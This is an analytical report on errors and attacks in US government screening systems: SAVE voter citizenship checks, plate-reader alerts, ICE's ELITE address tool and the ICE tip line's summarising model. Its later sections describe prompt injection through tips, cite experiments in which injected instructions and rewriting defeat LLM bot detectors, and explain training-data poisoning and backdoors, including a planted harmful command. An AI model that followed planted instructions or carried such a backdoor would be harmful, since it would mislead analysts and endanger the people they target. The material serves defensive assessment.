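Texas ran its whole voter roll through SAVE and announced in October 2025 that it had found 2,724 potential noncitizens. In Missouri, officials began with about 6,000 voters whose citizenship they had some reason to doubt. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune collected the results of later checks in both states.

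| County | Voters flagged | Found to be citizens | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duval, Texas | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Moore, Texas | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| Denton, Texas | 84 | at least 12 | at least 14% |
| Boone, Missouri | 74 | 41 | 55% |
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 558 | 81% |

The Missouri figures count the flags that the state withdrew after USCIS corrected its results. USCIS had to send corrections to at least five states. The people flagged in Boone County included a man whom the county clerk's staff had helped register to vote at his naturalisation ceremony.

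The smallest counties provide little evidence about Texas as a whole. Across the 97 Texas counties that gave the reporters data, just over 5 per cent of flagged voters proved to be citizens. That figure is a minimum, because it leaves out citizens who never answered the letter. In Denton County, officials got clear answers for only 26 of the 84 people flagged. Twelve were citizens, and 14 had stated on their forms that they were not, but election workers had registered them anyway. The share of wrong flags in the county was therefore between 14 per cent, if the other 58 people were all noncitizens, and 83 per cent, if they were all citizens.

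SAVE flagged 97 voters in Travis County, which includes Austin, but reports differ on how many of them had already proved their citizenship to the state's Department of Public Safety. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune put the number at 11, while The Washington Times, citing the county, puts it at 65. Sooknanan's ruling mentions an investigation that found 25 per cent. An assessor would need the county's case list to know which figure is right.

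### Why a tiny error rate can mean many wrong flags

Texas flagged 2,724 of about 18 million registered voters, or about one in 6,600. Even if all 2,724 were citizens, the false-flag rate (the share of citizens wrongly flagged) would be only about 0.015 per cent. The rate would be low whether few or all of the flags were wrong, so a low rate is almost no evidence of how many were.

| If this share of flags is wrong | Citizens wrongly flagged | False-flag rate |
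| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 136 | 1 in 132,000 |
| 22% | 599 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 50% | 1,362 | 1 in 13,000 |
| 100% | 2,724 | 1 in 6,600 |

A citizen's chance of a wrong flag is tiny in every row, but an official who receives a flag needs to know whether that particular person is a citizen. The answer depends heavily on how many noncitizens are on the roll, and when there are few, most flags can be wrong. Utah's audit in April 2026 found 27 noncitizens and 25 likely ones among more than 2 million voter records, according to Friedman and Orey. At the same rate, Texas would have about 470. Even if SAVE caught all of them, 83 per cent of its 2,724 flags would be wrong. The true share of wrong flags is probably lower, because Texas has a larger immigrant population than Utah.

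Overall accuracy hides this problem. Suppose the Texas roll contains 2,000 noncitizens, an invented figure.

- A tool that flags nobody is wrong about 2,000 people out of 18 million, so it is 99.99 per cent accurate.
- A tool that flags 2,724 citizens and misses all 2,000 noncitizens is wrong about 4,724 people, so it is 99.97 per cent accurate.

Both tools are useless, and the second also harms thousands of people. An assessor should therefore ask what share of the flags are correct (the positive predictive value, or precision). The operator can estimate this by tracing a random sample of flags to documentary proof. The operator should report unresolved cases separately, since counting them as noncitizens overstates the tool's precision.

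The assessor should also ask for the false-flag rate among naturalised citizens, because the average for all voters mostly reflects people born in the United States. Missouri's results suggest how large the difference may be. If the 558 flags withdrawn in St. Louis County all came from the group of about 6,000 that the state first checked, SAVE wrongly flagged at least 9 per cent of that group, about 600 times the highest possible rate for Texas voters as a whole.

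Neither measure shows how many noncitizens SAVE misses. To find that out, someone would have to check a sample of the voters it cleared.

### What the 98 per cent figure measures

USCIS told Congress that SAVE's accuracy fell from 99 per cent in 2024 to 98 per cent in 2025, and the agency lowered its target from 99 to 97 per cent. The Washington Times explains that these figures measure how often employees reached the right answer in manual checks. They can't be accuracy rates for the automated match, because a 2 per cent error rate across the Texas voter roll would mean 360,000 mistakes.

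The fall still matters because the manual check is the last federal safeguard before a state receives a flag. USCIS said that cases had become more complex and that it had lost many experienced employees in government-wide buyouts, but it did not explain the lower target. Rosemary Jenks of the Immigration Accountability Project, which wants the government to add more data to SAVE, told the newspaper she was "pretty happy" with 98 per cent for a government program.

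However, 98 per cent accuracy in manual checks doesn't mean that 98 per cent of flags are right. Suppose staff check 10,000 people, of whom 9,500 are citizens, and decide correctly 98 per cent of the time for both citizens and non-citizens.

- They wrongly flag 2 per cent of 9,500 citizens, or 190 people.
- They correctly flag 98 per cent of 500 noncitizens, or 490 people.
- Of the 680 flags, 190 are wrong, or 28 per cent.

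### The government's defence

Brian Broderick, who leads the USCIS division that oversees SAVE, acknowledged to ProPublica and The Texas Tribune that SAVE can't always find the latest citizenship information for people born abroad. He said the system is meant to confirm citizenship where it can, and that states must decide how to handle everyone else. He also denied that the launch was reckless or untested. On this view, a flag starts a check, so a wrong flag does not by itself remove anyone from the voter roll.

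The early results partly support him. According to government records described by ProPublica, by late August 2025 SAVE had identified 96.3 per cent of the voters it checked as citizens, 0.04 per cent as noncitizens and 0.5 per cent as dead. The system therefore clears most voters quickly, and chief election officials in several states told the Associated Press that the overhaul had made it more useful as one tool among others (Swenson (2026)). It has also found real noncitizens, including the 14 in Denton County.

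For the remaining 3.1 per cent, SAVE could not find the person or needed more information. This group was nearly 80 times as large as the one flagged as noncitizens. USCIS's standard agreement requires election offices to take further steps and, if SAVE still can't confirm citizenship, to ask the voter for proof. An office that took these steps and found no other evidence would have to write to about one voter in 32.

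A flag can do more than start a check, depending on how officials respond to it. Missouri told county officials to make flagged voters temporarily unable to vote before anyone had verified the results. Its secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, later conceded that a question about this was a "good point". Texas told the court that it does not cancel anyone's registration on the basis of a SAVE result alone, but it told counties to remove people who did not answer a request for proof of citizenship. A citizen flagged because of an outdated code could therefore lose their registration if they missed the letter.

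Texas also had better evidence. Its Department of Public Safety keeps proof of citizenship for people who registered to vote while getting a driving licence, but the secretary of state's office neither checked those files nor told counties to check them. Potter County did check, and quickly found that three of its nine flagged voters had proof on file.

The federal government also acts on flags itself. The Washington Times reports that by March 2026 officials had referred more than 20,000 names to Homeland Security Investigations, the department's detective branch. A wrongly flagged citizen could therefore come to the attention of federal investigators as well as the county clerk.

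Users were skipping the follow-up check before the overhaul. An earlier federal audit, GAO's *Immigration Status Verification for Benefits*, measured how often agencies failed to request the additional verification that SAVE had called for.

### The courts and the first systematic study

On 22 June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan struck down the expanded system. She held that sharing Social Security data in this way violated the Social Security Act and the Privacy Act, and that the agencies had not given the public a proper chance to comment. She did not rule on the claim that the data's inaccuracy itself violated the Privacy Act. But she found that states were removing citizens from their rolls based on wrong information, and she cited internal DHS documents warning that poor Social Security data "could cause incomplete or false results".

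On 25 September, the Supreme Court allowed the government to use the system again while the case continues. According to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026), the majority reasoned that the lower court's order blocked individual checks that federal law permits even shortly before an election. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in dissent that the majority had not considered the possible harm to voters. In its appeal, the government said SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 (0.044 per cent) as potential noncitizens.

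The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, published the first systematic study of SAVE's accuracy on 7 December. It found that 22 per cent of the people flagged were citizens and that the true share was probably higher, reports Stella (2026) in *1 in 5 ‘potential noncitizens’ flagged by DHS database are citizens*. The detailed data came from four jurisdictions, so rates may differ in other states. The study concluded that SAVE "performs poorly" when used alone to determine citizenship but is valuable as a first screen, according to Nissenbaum (2026) in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable*. This supports Broderick's account of what the tool can do and the clerks' refusal to suspend voters because of a flag.

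### Police alert lists and armed stops

People have much less time to correct an error on a police alert list than one in a citizenship check. Texas gave flagged voters 30 days to respond, but a driver whose plate matches an entry for a stolen car may face armed officers within minutes. The Institute for Justice's database includes both such errors and deliberate misuse.

In San Francisco in March 2009, a license plate reader on a patrol car misread a 3 on Denise Green's plate as a 7. The resulting number belonged to a wanted truck. Officers held Green at gunpoint and handcuffed her, although she was driving a Lexus. A federal appeals court held in *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014) that a jury should decide whether the stop was lawful, given that the officers had not checked the plate by eye.

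In November 2018, sheriff's deputies in Contra Costa County, California, stopped privacy campaigner Brian Hofer and his brother at gunpoint in a rental car after a license plate reader correctly read the plate but matched it to an incorrect record. According to the lawsuit Hofer later filed, someone had reported the car stolen and police had recovered it, but the entry had stayed on the alert list.

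These two errors need different checks. An officer can catch a misread plate by comparing the photograph, the alert and the car ahead. In Hofer's case, that comparison would have made the alert look more convincing, because the plate and car matched the entry. To catch an outdated entry, the officer has to ask the agency that made it whether the car is still missing. A more accurate camera would help prevent misreads like the one in Green's case, but it wouldn't correct outdated entries like the one in Hofer's.

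A match can also be wrong when both the reading and the record are correct. In Aurora, Colorado, in August 2020, police held a woman and four girls at gunpoint after her plate number matched that of a stolen motorcycle with a Montana plate. Like the two Jane Smiths, the vehicles shared an identifier that was unique only when combined with another detail, in this case the state.

An assessor should measure these errors separately. Comparing a sample of alert photographs with the plate numbers the software produced would reveal misreadings and wrong matches. Tracing a sample of alert-list entries back to their original cases would reveal outdated ones. The assessor should also measure how long a deletion takes to reach every copy of the list, since a correction in the central database doesn't help a driver if the patrol car still has an outdated copy.

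### How an error in ELITE could spread

ELITE, the tool immigration officers use to find addresses, can make both kinds of error. It uses commercial language models to extract addresses from rap sheets and warrants, then puts them into a standard format. DHS lists Palantir as the supplier and June 2025 as the start date. It says the models work with live data from several sources, including ICE's main enforcement database. The inventory entry for ELITE gives no error rate.

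The model could misread a document, as the plate reader misread Green's plate. A rap sheet may contain several addresses, such as the person's home, a former home and the place of an arrest, and the model could choose the wrong one or drop a flat number. It could also accurately copy an outdated address from a ten-year-old warrant, and improving the model would not correct that error.

A wrong address could then pass through several stages:

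1. ELITE puts the address into the standard format, so it looks as reliable as a correct one.
2. The address appears on the officer's map as part of a lead, with a confidence score.
3. The officer approves the lead and shares it with another office, where staff may assume that a colleague has verified the address.
4. If someone copies the address into a new report or database, a later search may find two records that agree, although both come from the same mistake.

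DHS's main safeguard is that officers review and validate the leads before acting. This can work if they open the original document and look for newer evidence of where the person lives. But DHS bought the tool because these documents are slow and difficult to read, so busy officers have a strong reason to skip that step. At an invented accuracy rate of 98 per cent, a model that extracts 10,000 addresses would get 200 wrong. Officers would miss 20 of those if they caught nine in ten, and 100 if they caught only half.

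An error may also harm someone with no record in the system. A wrong address in ELITE could send officers to a family who have no connection to the case and no reason to know the record exists. A wrong SAVE result, by contrast, affects the voter whose details the state uploaded, and that voter can show a passport or naturalisation certificate.

An assessor should therefore compare a sample of ELITE's addresses with the original documents, and separately check whether the intended person still lives at each address. ELITE should store each address with the date of its source document and a link to it. Officers could then see how old the information is, and staff who found an error could trace and correct every copy.

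## False tips and hidden instructions: the ICE tip line

Anyone with a web browser can deliberately send a false accusation to the ICE tip line, whereas the errors in SAVE and on the police alert lists appear to have been unintentional. Since May 2025 a language model has summarised each web tip for the analyst who handles it, so a hostile sender can now try to mislead the software as well as the analyst. People have flooded an ICE hotline and several similar government forms with false reports, but as of early December 2026 no attack on the AI part of the tip line is publicly known.

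### How a tip reaches a field office

ICE's web form has fields for the type of crime suspected, the people involved and the location, and senders may stay anonymous. On the form, ICE warns that a false statement can lead to a fine or prison and asks people not to send the same tip twice. The form ends with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated submissions. ICE's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), an official notice about the form, gives an estimate of 515,358 respondents. If that is a yearly figure, as such estimates usually are, it amounts to about 1,400 tips a day.

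According to the DHS inventory entry, the language model adds a short English summary to each tip, whatever language the sender used, and recommends a case category from a fixed list. Analysts can also click a button to translate the sender's account of the suspected crime. Palantir supplies the tool, which went live on 2 May 2025. Hendrix notes that WIRED has also described the tool and a contract that appears to cover it.

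DHS expects the tool to help analysts find urgent tips sooner and see roughly what a tip is about before reading the details. The analysts then search DHS, police and immigration databases, write a report and refer the lead to the office responsible for the area. Tips about immigration benefit fraud go first to USCIS, which has jurisdiction over about 80 per cent of them, according to ICE's reply to public comments on an earlier revision of the form.

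Some tips come from police officers. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS revamps ICE tip line* records that in June 2025 DHS promised the line more staff and resources. In December ICE added fields where officers can enter a person's immigration status and criminal history. Officers use the same public website as everyone else, and staff may well trust a tip more if the sender claims to be an officer, so an assessor should check how ICE verifies that claim.

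### The "not high-impact" label

DHS classes the tip tool as not high-impact. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) explains that federal policy presumes certain uses to be high-impact, including some in law enforcement. The inventory lists the tip tool under law enforcement. It places ELITE, the address tool, among the uses presumed to be high-impact, but not the tip tool. By Hendrix's count, 134 of the 238 entries have the same plain "not high-impact" label.

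The label is defensible because the model only summarises and suggests, and ICE says it takes no enforcement action based solely on a tip. An analyst and a field office both review the case before officers act.

Froude (2026), of the legal organisation Democracy Forward, disputes this kind of reasoning in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*. One of her main examples is a border tower that alerts agents when it detects a person. She argues that reviewers cannot judge a case independently of an output they have already seen, because the software has chosen what to include and they cannot unsee the result. The order in which analysts read tip-line material makes this concern more serious. An analyst who has just read that an employer is holding workers' passports will probably look for passports in the details, and may miss a line suggesting that the sender was recently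 fired.

Froude did not test this argument on tip analysts, but ICE could. It could give two groups of analysts the same tips and show only one group the summaries, some of them deliberately wrong. If that group made more mistakes on the tips with wrong summaries, the human review would be weaker than the label implies.

### Flooding the form

Flooding the tip line with false reports takes many submissions but little skill. One person with a script has to get past the CAPTCHA, but a crowd of real people can just solve it. The analyst then has a long queue to go through, often full of obvious jokes, while a report about a trafficked worker waits among them.

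In 2020 Dallas police asked the public to send video of illegal activity at protests through the department's app. K-pop fans sent clips of performers instead, and the app soon went offline, which the department attributed to technical difficulties. Hoax reports swamped a Missouri form for complaints about transgender health care in 2023 and a Utah form for complaints about toilet use in 2024. In early 2025 people sent film scripts and jokes to an email address that the Trump administration had set up for reporting colleagues' diversity work.

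ICE's clearest case of false reports is from April 2017, when it opened a telephone hotline for victims of crimes by immigrants. Opponents called to report space aliens, and an ICE official told Fox News that the calls caused significant delays, according to Security Sales & Integration (2017). The official had an interest in blaming the callers, but joke calls could plausibly slow down a new phone line. The hotline had no language model and was separate from today's web form.

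A better-known story about the current tip line is false. In January 2025 a social media post claimed that ICE had paused the line because 90 per cent of callers were reporting Elon Musk. PolitiFact traced the claim to a satirical account. When its reporters called the line, a recording said that call volume was higher than normal and asked people to use the web form. The extra calls could equally have been jokes or sincere reports.

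A comedian set up a fake ICE tip line. It drew nearly 100 submissions, including one from a kindergarten teacher reporting a pupil's parents, and DHS asked police nationwide to look out for the comedian (Raw Story, *DHS on the lookout for prankster who set up fake ICE tipline*). The real system kept working, but ICE never received those tips, and the comedian learned the names of the people in them. ICE would have to search for imitation sites to find this problem, because penetration tests of its own servers would not detect it.

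Rate limits, which cap submissions from one connection, work well against a single automated program but poorly against a crowd. Duplicate detection catches the same film script pasted a thousand times, but it is less useful now that anyone can ask a language model for a thousand different versions of one story. Language models can also help the operator, because they are good at recognising jokes.

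To illustrate what a filter can do with invented figures, suppose 1,000 real tips arrive on a day when opponents send 9,000 false ones, and the filter stops 95 per cent of the false tips and 5 per cent of the real ones.

- The filter lets through 1,000 × 0.95 = 950 real tips.
- It lets through 9,000 × 0.05 = 450 false tips.
- Analysts therefore receive 1,400 tips, of which 32 per cent are false.

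The filter cuts the queue from 10,000 tips to 1,400, so the flood mostly fails, but it also discards 50 real tips a day. ICE tells senders that it does not provide status updates, so they would not know that their tips had been discarded. The filter should therefore move suspect tips to a slower queue instead of deleting them, and staff should read a random sample of that queue to estimate how many real tips it contains.

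The example also assumes that false tips can be told apart from real ones. If all 9,000 were as convincing as real tips, a filter that read only the text would stop 5 per cent of them and let through 8,550. Analysts would have to search databases for thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. Senders can make this worse by describing every invented case as a kidnapping, because the tool is partly meant to put urgent categories first.

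### A false accusation against a chosen person

Someone who wants to harm a particular person can submit a false tip with only a name, an address and a believable story. The analyst sees an ordinary tip with an accurate summary. No test of the model would find a fault, because the software has done what DHS bought it to do.

ICE's screening does little to stop false tips, because tip line staff check whether a tip is "actionable", not whether it is credible. According to ICE, "actionable" can mean that the allegation falls within the department's powers, that staff can identify the people involved or contact the sender, and that the tip gives a location, so they know which office should handle it. An angry former partner can easily supply these details, but an honest stranger who saw something worrying through a van window may not have them.

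The database search can make a false tip look stronger. Suppose a landlord falsely accuses a tenant of selling forged documents. The search confirms that the tenant exists, lives at that address and was born abroad. The landlord already knew these facts, and none of them is evidence that the tenant sold forged documents, but the analyst's report now lists them as confirmed alongside the allegation.

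Summaries may also remove clues that a tip is spiteful. Such tips often contain insults, old grievances and irrelevant details about the sender's personal life. If a model reduces one to two neutral sentences, it could read like a report from a careful witness. The analyst can still find the clues in the original, which is a good reason to show it beside the summary.

Before the tip line used AI, ILRC, a US organisation that trains immigration advocates, warned in its *Comment in Response to the DHS/ICE Notice of Revision* (2023) that the form invites malicious reports, including in domestic violence cases. ICE replied that tips are only a starting point for research and pointed to a federal law that protects certain victims of abuse and trafficking. Under that law, officials may not find such a victim deportable based only on information from the abuser. Under department policy, staff should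 treat that information as inherently suspect and take no action without independent corroboration.

This is a good rule, but it is hard to apply to an anonymous tip because the analyst has to know or guess that the sender is the abuser. ICE also says the law covers only a small subset of noncitizens. Requiring names would help, though ICE objects that it would deter people who fear for their safety, some of whom are victims themselves.

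ICE says it has investigated and arrested people for knowingly sending false tips, but gives no number. Such arrests may discourage others, but they come after the false tip has done its harm. According to the tip form, a sender's internet address could become part of a report, so tips are not completely anonymous.

The best defence here is to corroborate the allegation itself with evidence from a source other than the sender. Five tips about the same restaurant don't corroborate each other if one competitor wrote them all. Duplicate detection should therefore look for repeated targets as well as repeated wording, and alert the analyst when several tips about one person arrive close together. Those tips could also come from neighbours who saw the same crime, so the analyst should check them rather than discard them.

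ICE should also keep the label "unverified allegation" attached to the information wherever it goes. If an analyst's report enters a database without that label, another tool may later retrieve it as an ordinary government record. The field office should report whether each lead proved true. Without those results, nobody can say how many accusations were false or whether the summaries made the false ones harder to spot.

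### Hidden instructions in a tip

Prompt injection requires only access to the form. A planted instruction could make the model write a misleading summary, pick the wrong category or produce no summary. The analyst would see a normal-looking summary or find it unexpectedly missing. The planted text would still be in the original tip, where a careful reader might notice it.

The design limits the damage in some ways. The model can recommend only categories from the fixed list, and the inventory entry does not mention an ability to close tips or search databases. Attackers also cannot see whether an attack worked, because ICE does not show senders the summary. They could practise on a similar commercial model, but would not know whether ICE's version behaved the same way.

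Hidden instructions also offer an attacker limited gains. If the model handles each tip separately, as the inventory entry implies, an injected instruction can distort only the summary of the tip that contains it. A sender who wants to frame someone can write a convincing lie instead. Injection helps mainly when the attacker wants the summary to differ from the original, for instance so that a weak tip reaches the urgent queue. The risk would grow considerably if ICE later let the model compare tips, search case files or send leads onward by itself.

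Tips in other languages need particular care because an analyst who cannot read the original depends on the translation. If the same model translates and summarizes a tip, one planted instruction might affect both the translation and the summary. ICE could send a sample of these tips to a human translator.

The usual technical defence is to keep instructions separate from data, for example by marking where the tip begins and ends and telling the model not to follow any instructions inside it. This helps, but the model may still follow them. Showing the analyst the original tip next to the summary is a defence that does not depend on the model. ICE could also have the analyst read the original first whenever a tip contains text that seems to address a machine.

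Monitoring of public posts is more exposed to hidden instructions than the tip line is, because the people being monitored write the input. Someone who wants their account to look harmless can put such an instruction in their own posts. The main recent experiment on this question concerns software that tries to tell bots from real people.

### Experiments on bot detectors

*Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* (Orenstein and Birman, 2026) tested three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, on 2,000 Twitter accounts from a research collection, half bots and half people. The researchers gave each model an account's profile details and posts and asked for a one-word verdict. The attackers could change what the bots posted but could not see inside the models.

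They tried two kinds of attack. In a rewriting attack, a language model rephrased a bot's posts to sound more human. The simplest version used only a prompt requesting this. Others used examples of real accounts, feedback from a bot classifier, or information about features, such as topic and mood, that tend to reveal bots. In an injection attack, the bot's posts included an instruction to the detector. The instruction either dictated a conclusion or was meant to trigger a safety refusal or endless output.

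The table gives the number of bots that each model caught out of 1,000.

| Attack | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 993 | 865 | 45 |
| Rewriting, average of 12 versions | 836 | 286 | 80 |
| Rewriting, most damaging version | 648 | 65 | 4 |
| Injection that dictates the verdict | 123 | 1 | 15 |
| Injection that triggers a refusal | 314 | 21 | 245 |
| Injection that demands endless output | 19 | 16 | 57 |

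Mistral labeled almost every account human even before any attack, so its results are of little use for judging attacks. Gemma and Llama worked well on unaltered accounts. After rewriting alone, Gemma caught fewer than three bots in ten on average, while Llama still caught most of them. Both models failed under injection, and Llama went from missing 7 bots in 1,000 to missing at least 686.

The paper reports that accuracy fell by up to 48 percentage points, but this figure understates the effect of the injections because half of the accounts belonged to real people, and the injections did not change the verdicts on them. Llama judged 823 of the 1,000 real people correctly throughout, so its accuracy would still have been 41 per cent if it had missed every bot. An assessor who wants to know whether an attack works should ask what share of attacked items get through.

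Rewriting did less harm, but it leaves no suspicious instruction for a reviewer to find. Against Llama, the simplest request did more damage on average than more elaborate ones, so an attacker would need no special knowledge.

Some defences made matters worse. The next table shows average accuracy across the three injection attacks.

| Defence | Llama | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48.8% | 46.6% |
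| General warning that someone may have tampered with the posts | 38.9% | 24.9% |
| Warning with examples of tampering | 25.1% | 23.6% |
| Warning that lists typical signs of tampering | 80.1% | 54.9% |
| Known-answer check | 86.3% | 50.3% |

A known-answer check adds a question whose answer the operator already knows. If the model gets it wrong, it is probably following instructions in other text. The check worked well for Llama overall, but when injections dictated the verdict, Llama still caught only 407 bots in 1,000. With the same check, Gemma labelled about 98 per cent of real people as bots. A defence that works on one model can therefore make another useless, so an agency needs to repeat its tests whenever a supplier changes the model.

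Asking a model to detect the tampering gave similarly uneven results. When asked a simple question, Llama detected 98 per cent of the injections that dictated a verdict but almost none of those that triggered a refusal. The known-answer check detected 88 per cent of the injections that triggered a refusal but only 17 per cent of those that dictated a verdict.

Orenstein and Birman therefore combined several checks in a system called LSABRE. Its detectors vote on whether an account's text looks manipulated, and suspicious accounts go to the classifier with extra protective instructions. They report 86 per cent accuracy for LSABRE, compared with 73 per cent for undefended models under attack. LSABRE caught 855 of every 1,000 bots and wrongly flagged 130 of every 1,000 people.

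The 73 per cent in that comparison equals the average for Llama and Gemma under rewriting attacks alone. Under injection, their average was 48 per cent. The paper does not divide LSABRE's result by type of attack, so it is unclear how well the system copes with the more damaging kind. The authors also chose LSABRE's parts based on which defences had worked best against these same attacks, and they do not describe an attacker who knew about the system and tried to get round it.

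When the researchers repeated the test without attacks about six months later, Gemma's accuracy had fallen by 10 points and Llama's by 6. They suggest that updates to the models may explain this, but they ran the models on their own computer with settings meant to give the same answer every time, and a stored model does not change by itself. Until someone finds the cause, small differences between defences in this study deserve little weight. The collapse under injection is far too large to be explained by this drift.

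Even if LSABRE performed as well as its published figures, it would cause problems in a monitoring system. Suppose, for illustration, that an agency checks 100,000 accounts, of which 5,000 are bots. LSABRE would catch 4,275 bots and wrongly flag about 12,350 people, so roughly three in four flags would be wrong. If the agency ignored the flagged accounts, it would miss posts from thousands of real people, possibly including threats or calls for help.

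### How well newer models resist

These three models are small and old, and the commercial models behind ICE's tool are probably much more capable, so the failure rates above are not a reliable estimate for the tip line. Newer models refuse many planted instructions, but the measured refusal rate depends heavily on how researchers test them.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. The earlier tests had mainly used fixed lists of known attacks, which a defence can learn to recognise. A supplier's claim that its model blocks 99 per cent of injections therefore means little unless the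 testers could keep adapting their attacks.

Another approach is to limit what can happen if the model is fooled. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) describe their system, CaMeL, in which one model plans the work from the user's request alone and another reads the untrusted text but cannot change the plan. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks in a standard test with provable security, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected system. That reduction seems acceptable for an assistant that can send messages or search databases.

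CaMeL would help much less with the current tip tool. It can stop a tip from making the software take an unauthorised action, but it does not stop the model from writing a false summary, and this tool mostly produces summaries. ICE still depends on analysts to catch false summaries by reading the original tips. An assessor should plant altered summaries of invented tips in a copy of the system and count how many the analysts catch, both on a normal day and when the queue is ten times as long.

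## Experiments on poisoned data and altered images

Poisoned training data can affect every later item that carries the attacker's chosen trigger, even after the planted material has disappeared from the web, whereas a false tip or hidden instruction affects only the item that contains it. Researchers have built such backdoors many times in laboratories, and others have used printed patterns to cause errors in camera systems without changing the model. Success rates are often high, but most of these experiments gave the attacker advantages that would be hard to get against a working surveillance system.

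### How training creates a backdoor

During training, a model predicts a label for each example, and the training program adjusts the model to bring its predictions closer to the labels supplied. Suppose an attacker adds pictures of ordinary cars with a small green sticker, all labelled "ambulance", to the training data of a vehicle classifier. The sticker predicts that label better than anything else in the pictures, so the model learns to rely on it and later classifies any car with the sticker as an ambulance. The usual accuracy test contains no stickers, so the score stays normal.

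Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, trace the method in deep neural networks to a 2017 experiment with digital stickers on stop signs. Two of the measures they define are the attack success rate and the model's performance on clean inputs. The attacker wants the first to be high and the second to stay about the same. In simplified form:

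> maximise Pr[ f(T(x)) = t ], subject to Pr[ f(x) = y ] ≥ a − ε and n ≤ N

- *x* is an ordinary input, such as a photograph, and *y* is its correct label.
- *f* is the model after training on the poisoned data, so *f(x)* is its output for *x*.
- *T(x)* is the same input with the trigger added, and *t* is the output the attacker wants.
- *Pr* is the share of inputs for which the statement in brackets is true.
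- *a* is the accuracy the model would have had without poisoning, and *ε* is the largest drop the attacker thinks nobody will notice.
- *n* is the number of planted items, and *N* is the most the attacker can get into the training data.

An ordinary accuracy test estimates only Pr[ f(x) = y ], which the attacker has taken care to keep high.

### 250 documents in a small and a large training set

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known recent experiment, by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training. Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which trained it to produce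 gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The researchers measured gibberish by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. Text was visibly worse once perplexity rose by 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents were not enough. The largest models were as vulnerable as the smallest, although they were trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

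The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or parts of words), so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens.

| | 600-million-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training text | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Share taken up by 250 documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed if an attack took 0.1% of the text | about 7,100 | about 155,000 |

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. On that assumption, a larger training set protects a model, because an attacker would need about 22 times as many documents to poison the larger model as to poison the smaller one. If 250 documents are enough to poison either model, the extra clean text does not protect the larger one, and its larger training set gives an attacker more places to plant poisoned documents.

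A likely reason is that clean documents do not contain the trigger, so training on them does little to counteract the poisoned ones. Larger models also learn from fewer examples. The backdoor may not be permanent, however. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect of a trigger that made a model switch from English to German.

In fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. An agency that fine-tunes a model on its own collection of posts therefore can't rely on the collection's size to protect against poisoning.

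Anthropic cautions that the finding may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Gibberish is also easy to notice, and an analyst who received a summary full of it would report a fault. A backdoor that made a model classify a threatening post as harmless would be far more useful to an attacker, but this experiment did not test one.

### Whether planted text reaches the model and survives

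*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment on a public web page would end up in a language model's training data. The researchers used saved copies of pages and posted nothing on real sites. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4 per cent had comments. When the researchers replaced existing comments with planted ones, 71.9 per cent survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the filters for language and quality.

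- The chance of inclusion is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13 per cent.
- Getting 250 documents into the training data would take attempts on about 250 ÷ 0.0013 = 190,000 pages.

That is too many for one person working by hand, but feasible for a group with automated accounts. The estimate relies on one public set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones. It also assumes the attacker can post on every page with comments, although many sites block automated posting.

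Poisoned text affects the finished product only if its effect lasts through the clean training that turns a raw model into that product. Graf and colleagues tried to make models favour one company over a rival. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1 per cent of the text raised the preference by 19 percentage points. Only 2.6 points of that increase remained after clean fine-tuning.

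A more specific backdoor persisted better. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a harmful computer command in models that they then trained as assistants on clean data. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of requests that contained a trigger made of ordinary text. It averaged 58.5 per cent on general ability tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean model, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

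But this took about 500,000 poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with a different trigger, a rare string of characters. Together, these held about as much text as the 250 longer documents in the earlier study. Success fell from 20 per cent of requests to 1.4 per cent, with only one training run at each level. The figure of 250 therefore should not be applied to complicated behaviour in a finished product.

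In the two 2026 studies, the company preference faded more in larger models, but the harmful command persisted more. This could be because the studies used different models and training methods, or because a vague preference is easier to train away than an exact response to a trigger. Model size alone is a poor guide to risk until someone tests both behaviors in the same models.

These attacks would be hard to carry out against ICE's tip tool because its commercial models were not trained on tips. An attacker would have to plant text before the supplier collected its training data, predict how the model would behave inside ICE's software, and hope the backdoor survived.

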